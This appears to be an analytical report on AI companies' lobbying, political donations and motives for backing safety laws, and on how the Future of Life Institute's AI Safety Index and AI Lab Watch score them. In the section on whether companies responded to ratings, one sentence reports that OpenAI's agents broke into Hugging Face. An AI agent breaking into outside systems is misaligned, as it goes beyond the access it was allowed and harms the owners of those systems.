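Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The gift therefore did not directly fund the other side of the same fight, although it had appeared to. Neither Anthropic nor the group had disclosed the restriction, and many newspapers had assumed the money could be used for those elections. The institute's staff noted in Anthropic's row that the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates, but did not mention the restriction.

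Anthropic has given more since. Public First Action had raised $80 million by September, half of it (about $40 million) from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The restriction on Anthropic's $40 million matters less than it seems to, because the gift still lets Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on elections. A non-profit of this kind may campaign in elections as long as that is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends the $40 million on educating the public, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on elections within that limit, though it might choose to spend much less. A rater could fairly count the gift as money spent for AI rules, but not as money that Anthropic spent on candidates.

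Attribution is simplest for Meta, because the company set up its own super PACs. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state AI regulation. Lau and colleagues wrote that it had pledged "tens of millions" to candidates in state races, which federal election filings do not cover. Yet the institute's staff mentioned neither of Meta's two super PACs in Meta's row on policy engagement, although they included in OpenAI's row a super PAC that OpenAI says it does not fund.

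### What a lobbying total leaves out

Federal lobbying reports provide the most official figures available. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Between July and September, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, the highest quarterly figures yet for both, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $5.64 million and OpenAI $3.75 million.

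The growth has been very fast. In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic, which had registered to lobby only that year, spent at least $50,000, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), while Google spent $3 million and Meta $5.1 million. Google still regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

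Anthropic has backed more AI safety laws than its rivals, and it spent more than OpenAI. The totals therefore don't support what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, has said according to Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation. A rater who marked companies down for spending would rank Anthropic below OpenAI, and one who treated spending as support for regulation would rank Google above both.

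A company's lobbying total shows little about which side it took. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, spent $2.15 million in the third quarter, almost exactly as much as Anthropic, and both companies listed export controls among their subjects. Amodei has asked Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would tighten those controls, while Nvidia presumably wanted them loosened, since it sells the chips. Their spending may have largely cancelled out, but the totals alone make it look as if they spent over $4 million on the same cause.

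Much of the money also goes to lobbying on issues unrelated to safety. OpenAI's filing covers copyright as well as oversight of frontier models, and Anthropic's includes a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity.

The totals are also hard to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition in the federal lobbying law, which excludes state lobbying, while Nvidia used one from the tax code, which includes it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals therefore omit anything they spent on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315.

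A rater could still use a total to measure how active a company is, much as InfluenceMap reports intensity separately from direction.

### Three rules applied to OpenAI and Google

Raters could decide in advance on a single rule for which lobbying counts as the company's. The narrowest rule counts only the company's own acts. A broader one also counts the acts of groups the company funds. Another also counts the acts of anyone the company could have stopped, whether or not it paid them.

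The three frontier safety laws enacted so far, in California, New York and Illinois, are a convenient test of rules for attributing lobbying. OpenAI's own record gets −1 for SB 53, where it sought an exemption, +1 for welcoming the RAISE Act at signature, and +2 for testifying for SB 315, an average of +0.7. Google itself took no position on any of the three. The associations it belongs to get −2 for outright opposition and −1 for "Oppose Unless Amended". If a rule counts several acts on one bill, the score for that bill is their average.

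| Rule | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Own acts only | +0.7 | No score |
| Own acts and those of groups it funds | +0.7 | −1.8 |
| Own acts and those it could have stopped | +0.2 | No score |

Counting only a company's own acts is the easiest rule to defend, because it is clear who wrote a letter. But it rewards Google for leaving its lobbying to CCIA. If the rater treats the lack of a company statement as neutral, Google scores better than a company that openly objects.

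Counting the groups a company funds moves Google from no score to almost the bottom of the scale but leaves OpenAI's score unchanged. TechNet's position on SB 53 was about as negative as OpenAI's, and Leading the Future does not count because the money came from Brockman, not the company. The rule therefore misses cases where an executive pays for something the company would rather not be seen to fund. It also treats paying dues to a group as fully endorsing its positions. With the discount for silence suggested above, Google's score would be −0.9.

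If a rating counts lobbying that the company could have stopped, OpenAI's score falls. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores gets −2, and averaging that with OpenAI's +1 on the RAISE Act gives the company −0.5 for the law. But OpenAI could have stopped only Brockman, not the whole super PAC. He and his wife supplied a fifth of its $125 million, so their share of the $54 million it spent is about $11 million. That is still seven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in its record quarter.

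Under a rule based on control, CCIA's lobbying doesn't count as Google's if Google could not have stopped it. A single member can't always get its way, since TechNet opposed SB 53 even though Anthropic endorsed the bill. Google may have more influence in CCIA than Anthropic has in TechNet, but outsiders can't see how an association reaches its positions. This makes the rule the hardest to apply, although it is the fairest in principle.

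The Future of Life Institute could add one question to its survey, asking each company which AI bills it disagreed on with a trade association it pays, and whether it said so before the vote.

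## Does support for regulation show good faith or self-interest?

Even a rater who is sure that an endorsement is the company's own can't tell from it why the company gave it. Commentators offer three explanations: the company sincerely wants the rule (good faith), it wants to handicap smaller rivals (regulatory capture), or it wants to look responsible (reputation management). They also disagree about opposition, which can come from a dislike of rules in general or from honest criticism of a badly drafted bill. A company can have several of these motives at once.

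### Good faith

Anthropic asks people to believe that its support for binding rules is sincere, and some outsiders do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, quotes a policy analyst who told them in 2024 that some companies could be "very much" on board with making public health and safety a priority.

The argument is that a law would still bind the company if a chief executive who cares about safety left or investors pushed for cuts. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) notes that Anthropic filed papers for a stock market listing in October 2026. Managers can more easily defend an expensive test to public shareholders if the law also requires it of their competitors.

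*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a similar idea mathematically. A regulator sets minimum safety standards. The developer of a general-purpose AI model then chooses how safe and how capable to make it, and specialist firms adapt it to particular uses. If the regulator sets suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists, the rules work as a commitment device, and safety and performance are both higher than with no regulation. A developer in that position might sincerely want rules for ordinary business reasons.

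Sceptics reply that a company chooses which rules to be bound by, and may choose differently in private. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthropic's public framework in June had asked Congress to override state laws only narrowly. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, promised to revise the draft's preemption clause "to better match the intentions" of that framework, in effect admitting that the two differed. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that leaves both state and federal regulation unconstrained.

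Cimino said the aim was for the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block dangerous models, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Under the June framework, a government agency could block a model itself. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi objected that the draft bill was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says it requires in return for overriding state laws. He also argued that a company that opens negotiations with such a text would probably accept something worse.

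The leaked draft is better evidence than a blog post because Anthropic did not write it for the public. It suggests that the company did want a federal law with some power to stop a model, and was willing to give up more state authority than it had said.

### Regulatory capture

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and that the state runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. A government can give firms subsidies, control over who enters their market, limits on substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine) and fixed prices. Firms organise to win these favours because each gains a lot, while customers each lose too little to organise against them. A standard example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which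 controlled entry to the US airline business and never approved a new trunk carrier (major national airline) in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked on regulation in government, explained why regulations can be popular. For example, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because drinkers bought from bootleggers when shops were closed. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments while pleasing both groups.

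The R Street Institute, which campaigns for preemption, applies Yandle's idea to AI. It argues that well-meaning groups persuade legislators to see a new technology mainly as a source of harm, and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules in their own favor. Yandle's theory doesn't require anyone to lie, and Anthropic could even be both a Baptist, who sincerely wants the rules, and a bootlegger, who profits from them.

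Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, argues that warnings about AI risk help large firms entrench themselves. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he dismissed such warnings from Altman and Amodei as "mostly distraction tactics".

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that the argument was as much about state rules as federal ones. Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard (Gizmodo). Sacks repeated the charge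 in August 2026, after leaving his post, on a podcast he co-hosts (Fortune, 2026).

In October 2026, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's proposals to slow development would impose costs that only rich, established companies could afford. Some people on the left share this worry but still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

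Good evidence shows that a rule can burden small firms more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Frey and Presidente found that the law cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore a disproportionate share of the loss. Johnson and colleagues found that websites moved to the large technology vendors that could afford to comply. None of these studies measured the gain in privacy, so they don't show that the law was a mistake. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI may be especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

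OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which large developers should have welcomed if strict rules mainly protected them. The cost of training also keeps newcomers out far more effectively than an audit does. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

Those who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have interests too. Mistral competes with the companies Mensch criticises, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate actors whose accusations of capture seem self-serving. Such accusations can still be correct. But under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a company's endorsement of regulation can't prove capture on its own.

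Stigler's theory also fits some AI proposals much better than others. The airlines benefited because a board decided which carriers could fly. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 and the blocking power Amodei wants would give officials similar control over entry to the market, but SB 53 does not. This is awkward for raters, because the rules that would bind a company most could also protect it best if it gained influence over the regulator.

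### Reputation management

A company may support regulation for the publicity, without any plan to disadvantage its rivals. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI companies wanted from the policy process, one answered "to look good". Another said that large companies may back a rule when their competitors are doing something unpopular. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

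Several critics of the industry hold this view. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses "ethics washing" to mean posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without taking meaningful action. Representative Casar made a similar point in saying that laws are better than blog posts.

Companies risk least by supporting regulation when legislators have no bill to vote on, as when Altman testified in 2023. Such a statement can still cause them trouble later, because journalists, employees and legislators can quote it back, as people still do with that testimony. Reputation is a weak explanation for endorsements made before a close or contested vote. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315 while the trade associations were fighting it, though they could have had much the same publicity by praising it after Governor Pritzker signed it. A legislator who needs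 an ally can use an endorsement whatever the company's motive.

### Honest criticism

A company can oppose a safety bill because the bill is bad. Stein-Perlman imagined a similar case, in which a company publicly backed the EU AI Act's goals while privately working to remove its flaws. He was replying to a reader who agreed that a company isn't automatically "bad" if its public and private advocacy differ, but who still wanted someone to investigate the difference.

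Stein-Perlman also argued that it may be right to reject a bill only slightly better than nothing and aim for one with less downside. Suppose a weak bill would do one unit of good, a better one would do five, and passing the first would rule out the second. Rejecting the weak bill makes sense if the chance of getting the better one is above 20%.

California shows the difficulty with this argument. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state passed SB 53, which has lower penalties and no power to stop a release. A critic who thought SB 1047's technical requirements were harmful could call this an improvement, but one who opposed it in the hope of a stronger bill would have ended up with a weaker one.

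Mensch's objection to the EU's plan to regulate foundation models may have been both honest and self-interested. In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted, he compared these models to the C programming language, which people can use to write malware. He argued that governments ban the malware, not the language. The argument is coherent, but his company, Mistral, built such models and stood to gain from an exemption. Cédric O, a former French minister who had joined Mistral, lobbied for one, according to Wei and colleagues.

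The model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* also counts against Mensch's position. In it, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist firms can make the final product less safe than no rules would, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to those firms.

Others worry that detailed criticism is a way to delay regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that opponents of regulation have used in past debates to put off rules until long after they were needed. CCIA's request that Illinois study AI auditing before requiring it fits that pattern, although the association was right that the field is young.

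A company that criticizes a bill in good faith should be able to say which text it would accept, and should support the bill if it gets that text. Anthropic partly meets this standard. It welcomed the RAISE Act after negotiators agreed to cut the fines Clark had complained about. But on SB 1047, it got much of what it asked for and still took a neutral position. Its defenders say it was trying to turn a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. Critics ask why it couldn't have accepted the compromise while saying that the original was better.

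### What studies of lobbying have found

Research on AI lobbying mostly describes companies pushing for less regulation. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed whether companies were using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. Most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

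The sample was small, and the researchers found part of it through their own contacts. The interviews took place before the main fight over SB 1047. One of the doubters reasoned that developers weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is much weaker now that Anthropic is seeking public investors.

Birhane and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying to disregard for existing law, and found 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

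The labelling was open to interpretation. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from a collection that the researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. The study is therefore a useful catalogue of tactics but a poor guide to how common each one is, and the researchers say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

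Companies might also capture regulators by flooding them with technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested part of this idea on 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to federal agencies about 40 AI proposals and requests for information. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over what regulators know.

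Private lobbying, which their data did not cover, has grown quickly. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI in 2025, up nearly 170% in three years. Moore's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that most of them worked for corporate interests.

Climate researchers can compare companies' words with their lobbying on a larger scale. In *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023), InfluenceMap judged that 58% of 293 large companies were at risk of making climate pledges that their lobbying contradicted. If AI developers behave similarly, their public calls for rules are a poor guide to what they ask for in private.

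Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) studied lobbying on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the US House in 2009 but never became law. They estimated which listed companies stood to gain or lose from it. Companies on both sides lobbied, but the expected losers were more effective, and lobbying overall lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points. So some corporate supporters had a financial reason to back the bill, and their lobbying helped it less than their opponents' lobbying hurt it.

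Motive is still hard to judge with larger datasets. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) combines companies' public positions on nine topics with their campaign donations and federal lobbying. Of the 836 companies, 78% filed at least one lobbying report between 2008 and 2025. Researchers can use such data to check whether companies that speak out also lobby more, but spending totals don't show whether a company lobbied for the position it announced.

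### Which observations would tell the motives apart

The most useful evidence of good faith is support for a rule that costs the supporter more than its rivals. Amanda Kennard argued in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) that companies may back climate regulation because it hurts their competitors more. A company with that motive would not back a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, and a company that only wanted good publicity could get it in less expensive ways.

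| What the company does | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Backs a rule that costs it more than its rivals | Good faith |
| Withdraws support when legislators exempt smaller firms | Regulatory capture |
| Calls for rules, then goes quiet when a bill nears a vote | Reputation management |
| Objects to particular clauses, then backs the bill once legislators fix them | Honest criticism |
| Backs a rule that requires what it already does | None in particular |

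Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is a good test case because the law's size thresholds determine who pays. Legislators had just raised the revenue threshold for its main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The table shows the cost of the main duties as a share of revenue, assuming they cost any developer $3 million a year and leaving out the lighter duties on smaller developers.

| Developer's annual revenue | No threshold | $100 million threshold | $500 million threshold |
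|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| $300 million | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Without a threshold, the smallest developer would pay 200 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, a pattern that capture theory predicts. The final law exempts the smallest developer. By endorsing the text with the higher threshold, Anthropic also accepted an advantage for mid-sized rivals. At least for this law, that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that Anthropic wanted state rules to hold back start-ups.

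Capture theory could still apply among the companies the law covers. The same compliance cost would be about 17 times as large a share of revenue for a developer with $600 million in revenue as for one with $10 billion. A former congressional staffer also told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. But by Anthropic's account, it and many other developers already did what SB 53 requires, so its main rivals had little catching up to do. SaferAI's nearly identical scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks support this.

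So the thresholds count against the charge that Anthropic backed the law to hold back start-ups, but they do little to establish good faith, because the law required little new of Anthropic. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rater thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be seeking good publicity. Suppose also that a sincere company would endorse a law like SB 53 90% of the time, and a publicity seeker that already complied would do so 60% of the time. After the endorsement, the rater should raise the probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 60%.

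The same calculation gives a bigger change for Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. If a sincere company would turn down such protection 60% of the time and a publicity seeker 20%, the chance that Anthropic is sincere rises from 50% to 75%. However, OpenAI would have lost the same protection, so the stance did not hurt Anthropic more than its rival.

Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he called a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement" in a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). This proposal is harder to judge. The delay would most hurt whichever company had the best unreleased model, and it would give a company that was behind time to catch up. The proposal could therefore be a sacrifice or a way to slow down OpenAI. Anthropic can judge which it is better than any rater can, though even Anthropic can't be certain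 what its rivals have not released.

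## How reliable are the scores, and do they change what companies do?

Raters can try to record a company's actions accurately, though they can't see its motives. The Future of Life Institute and Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch recorded AI developers' positions on the same bills. They agree on the clear cases, such as Google's opposition to SB 1047 and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53. They disagree where a company hedged, avoided naming the bill or let an executive speak for it.

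### Two records of the same events

| Company and bill | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | "Cautious support" | Neutral on the final text | A favourable opinion without a request to sign |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | "No public stance" in the evidence sheet; opposed in the summary | Opposed | A letter that did not name the bill |
| Anthropic, RAISE Act | "N/A" | Jack Clark critical | An executive's remarks, and a blank that staff carried forward |

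Both raters relied on Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom to judge its position on SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), the evidence sheet for the July 2025 index, quotes Anthropic's view that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" and calls this cautious support. It leaves out the next sentence, in which Anthropic said it was not certain. Stein-Perlman took that sentence into account and recorded a neutral position. The institute's label describes Anthropic's opinion of the bill, while his describes what the company asked Newsom to do. "Neutral" is the safer label because the letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

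The disagreement about OpenAI comes from its August 2025 letter to Newsom. AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* pointed out that the letter did not mention SB 53. The Future of Life Institute filed the letter under preemption, so it left the SB 53 entry as "No public stance". Stein-Perlman judged the letter by the effect it would have had on the bill. So did Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who said the letter was "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53".

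The index's reviewers also thought OpenAI had opposed the bill, which contradicts the institute's own entry. Staff could have avoided the problem by dropping the label and noting that OpenAI, without naming the bill, asked for an exemption for companies that signed the EU's code.

Leaving Anthropic's entry on the RAISE Act blank is defensible, because when Clark criticised the bill in June 2025, he said that Anthropic had no official position. But staff counted Elon Musk's post on SB 1047 as evidence about xAI, so they had no consistent rule for executives' statements.

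The labels for missing information also changed. In July 2025, the entries for Anthropic and xAI on the EU AI Act both read "No publicly available information found". By December, Anthropic's had become "N/A" and xAI's had become "No public stance". The original label means that a search found nothing, while "No public stance" means that the company has not taken a public position. "N/A" could mean either, or that the law does not apply.

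Some blank entries were also out of date. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's 2026 sheet still listed "N/A" for both. The sheet also omits Meta's mildly favourable comment on SB 53. Mistral's only entry is its chief executive's remark that European regulation is in a "workable state", and the sheet doesn't mention the company's lobbying of the French government against binding rules for its models. Because these gaps helped some companies and hurt others, they seem to result from haste rather than bias.

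At least eight links in the July 2025 sheet include a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses. Staff therefore seem to have found some of their sources with ChatGPT, a product of one of the companies they were grading. This doesn't make the linked articles less reliable, but a search assistant can easily miss a remark like Clark's.

The 2026 report contains other errors. Most are harmless, such as giving the length of the institute's survey as 35 questions in one place and 34 in another, but one might have affected grades. In the chapter on method, the description of the Governance and Accountability domain includes companies' "public and legislative messaging", but that domain's four indicators cover company structure and whistleblowing, and policy engagement is in a different domain. A reviewer who followed the description could have counted lobbying in the wrong domain, or in both.

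Scoring the three bills in the table from −2 to +2, and skipping blanks, gives Anthropic an average of +1.5 under the institute's labels (+1 for SB 1047 and +2 for SB 53) and +0.3 under Stein-Perlman's (0, +2 and −1). OpenAI averages −2 under both. Anthropic ranks well above OpenAI either way, so the order of those two is fairly reliable. But the choice of labels determines whether Anthropic comes out as a strong supporter of regulation or close to neutral.

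### Who is doing the judging

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the laws that companies are graded on, and it supported SB 53. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the December 2025 index, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that US AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for state and federal AI rules.

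Some of the index's indicators also measure a company's dealings with the institute. One is whether the company's leaders signed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both count towards the same domain grade as lobbying.

One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, has a closer connection to a bill in the evidence because she is the founder and president of Encode. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode Justice, as the group was then called, as one of the bill's three sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an organisation that promotes a bill and usually helps to write it. The evidence Revanur received included Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and TechNet's opposition to it, so she could grade companies on whether they had helped or hindered her own organisation's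 bill.

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode and another SB 53 sponsor, the Secure AI Project, registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before legislators there introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. In December 2024, Encode also filed a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

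(Musk himself gave the institute $10 million in 2015, years before he founded xAI. If the gift bought any goodwill, it doesn't show in xAI's F.)

The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and their "absence of conflicts of interest". It publishes the evidence and the grading scale, and averages the reviewers' grades so that no single opinion decides a score. Reviewers called Google DeepMind and OpenAI hostile on regulation but still gave both a B-, so the grades don't look like retaliation by a campaign group.

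Campaign experience also helps a reviewer. Someone who worked on SB 53 would know what OpenAI's letter was about, however the evidence sheet described it. The institute doesn't say who made the comment about OpenAI's opposition, so it may not have come from Revanur.

Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The institute does not say what it counts as a conflict. If it means only money from the companies, every reviewer may be free of one, but that definition would not cover Revanur's connection to SB 53. Readers can check the published evidence but not the grades. Averaging helps, but some scores are very close. If all seven reviewers graded Information Sharing, one who marked a company a full letter lower than the others would cut its overall score by about 0.02. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud to fifth place by 0.01.

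The institute could remove most of the doubt without naming reviewers. It could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously, so that readers could leave out one reviewer at a time and see whether any letter grade or ranking changed. It could also ask reviewers to declare the bills they have worked on and not to grade domains where those bills are evidence. A more demanding check would be to give the same evidence to a second panel that included people who opposed SB 1047 on its merits. If the two panels' grades differed no more than individual reviewers' grades do, readers could stop worrying that reviewers' politics had affected the scores.

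AI Lab Watch has a similar problem. It is listed as a supporter of SB 53, and its records are one man's judgment, with no colleagues to offset his mistakes. But each entry is short and has a source, so a reader who disagrees can check it.

### What the scales take for granted

The index's grading scale treats more regulation as better, since a company has to push for stronger standards in legislatures to fit the description of an A. The institute says it has the narrower aim of finding companies that support "sensible protections", but the scale doesn't test whether a bill is sensible.

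Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, opposed SB 1047 but praised SB 53's "respect for technical reality", according to AI News. A company with the same views would have a mixed record, which fits a C, even if it had good reasons for both positions. The institute could reply that most corporate opposition to safety bills is less thoughtful, and that an exception for good reasons would invite every company to claim it. That is probably right about most companies. A rater could limit the exception to companies that publish the bill text they would accept, because that is hard to fake.

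Even so, the assumption is weaker in practice. Peng Zhang, Z.ai's chief executive, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, a stricter position than any American developer has taken, but Z.ai still got a D in the domain.

Another assumption is that a company's public record resembles its private one. Raters know about OpenAI's early lobbying on the EU AI Act because journalists obtained documents from EU officials. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so nobody can use it to get a company's letters to a senator. A developer that asked for weaker rules in Brussels therefore has a worse public record than one that made the same request in Washington without it being reported.

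Companies could be doing a large amount of lobbying out of public view. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that a quarter of all federal lobbyists reported working on AI issues, though its count included data centres and autonomous vehicles. Most of that work has nothing to do with frontier safety. But a handful of endorsements is a small sample of what a company asks government for, and the company chooses which positions to endorse publicly.

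Scoring Chinese developers raises a different problem, because the index judges them mainly on whether they helped to draft government standards. The Future of Life Institute explains that standards such as the one DeepSeek helped to draft are legally voluntary but hard to ignore, because regulators use them to decide whether a company has met its binding duties. DeepSeek therefore helped to write a standard that regulators would use to judge it, so its participation doesn't show that it wanted a strict one.

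Silence is also harder to interpret when the company is Chinese. The institute's sheet cites a *Reuters* report that Beijing told DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. xAI chose not to take a position on SB 53, but DeepSeek may not be free to choose, so its silence is weak evidence of what it wants. A rater could mark such entries "cannot be judged", but then there would be less reason to rank the two companies on one list.

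### Have companies responded to the ratings?

A rating can change how a company behaves if people the company depends on, such as customers, investors or engineers, act on it. Tegmark's claim that the index affects "internal discussions" comes from an interested party, so outsiders have to look for other evidence that it does.

The clearest sign that the index affects what companies do is that some of them answer its survey. Cumming described the participation of five companies in December 2025 as "a win for transparency". Five also replied in 2026, although xAI, which had answered before, did not. The survey has drawn out some information that the companies had little reason to volunteer. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and Meta said that its full whistleblowing policy is not public. But answering the survey also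 earns credit in the index, and it is much easier than changing a safety practice or a lobbying position.

The ratings are harder to credit for Meta's fuller safety framework, which helped the company rise from sixth place to fourth. The institute itself links the new frameworks from Meta and four other companies to approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU. SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so Meta would have needed one regardless of its grade.

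Anthropic's record suggests that good grades have limited influence too. In February 2026, when it had the index's highest overall grade, the company weakened its pledge to pause. The reviewers criticised the change, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse it.

OpenAI's positions on regulation changed in the direction the institute wanted, but there are better explanations than the institute's advice. In July 2026 the institute advised OpenAI to bring its policy positions into line with its safety commitments. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it endorsed four state bills. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, however, and Chris Lehane attributed the company's change of view on some of the bills to a jump in AI capabilities. The company had also testified for Illinois's SB 315 in May, before the institute gave its advice. Outsiders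 could credit the index only if an internal document or a statement from OpenAI mentioned it.

Legislators have less use for this kind of rating, because companies and trade associations send their positions directly to committee staff. Corporate buyers may use the safety grades, as eWeek suggested, but a buyer who wants a reliable model has no obvious reason to care whether its developer backed an audit law in Illinois.

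Judging by climate policy, investors are a more promising audience. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of large investors, uses InfluenceMap's assessments to judge whether companies' lobbying is consistent with the Paris Agreement. In 2019, after pressure from investors, Shell reviewed its trade associations and left the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers over disagreements on climate policy. The pressure probably mattered more than any published score, but ratings gave investors something specific to ask about.

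Investors would find it harder to press AI developers in this way. OpenAI is private, and so was Anthropic when it filed for a listing in October. Meta and Alphabet have public shareholders, but their founders control most of the votes, so a shareholder resolution about CCIA's lobbying could fail even if most other investors supported it.

### What studies of other ratings found

In fields with more companies and better data than AI, researchers have tested whether ratings change companies' behaviour. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied environmental ratings by KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their environmental record. The researchers tracked several hundred companies' toxic emissions, using figures that factories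 must report to the US government.

Companies that received a poor rating from KLD later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. The difference came mainly from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, such as those in heavily regulated industries. KLD did not assign poor ratings at random, and companies with unusually bad records may improve anyway. But the result is better evidence than a rater's account of its own influence, because the researchers measured conduct with data that KLD did not produce.

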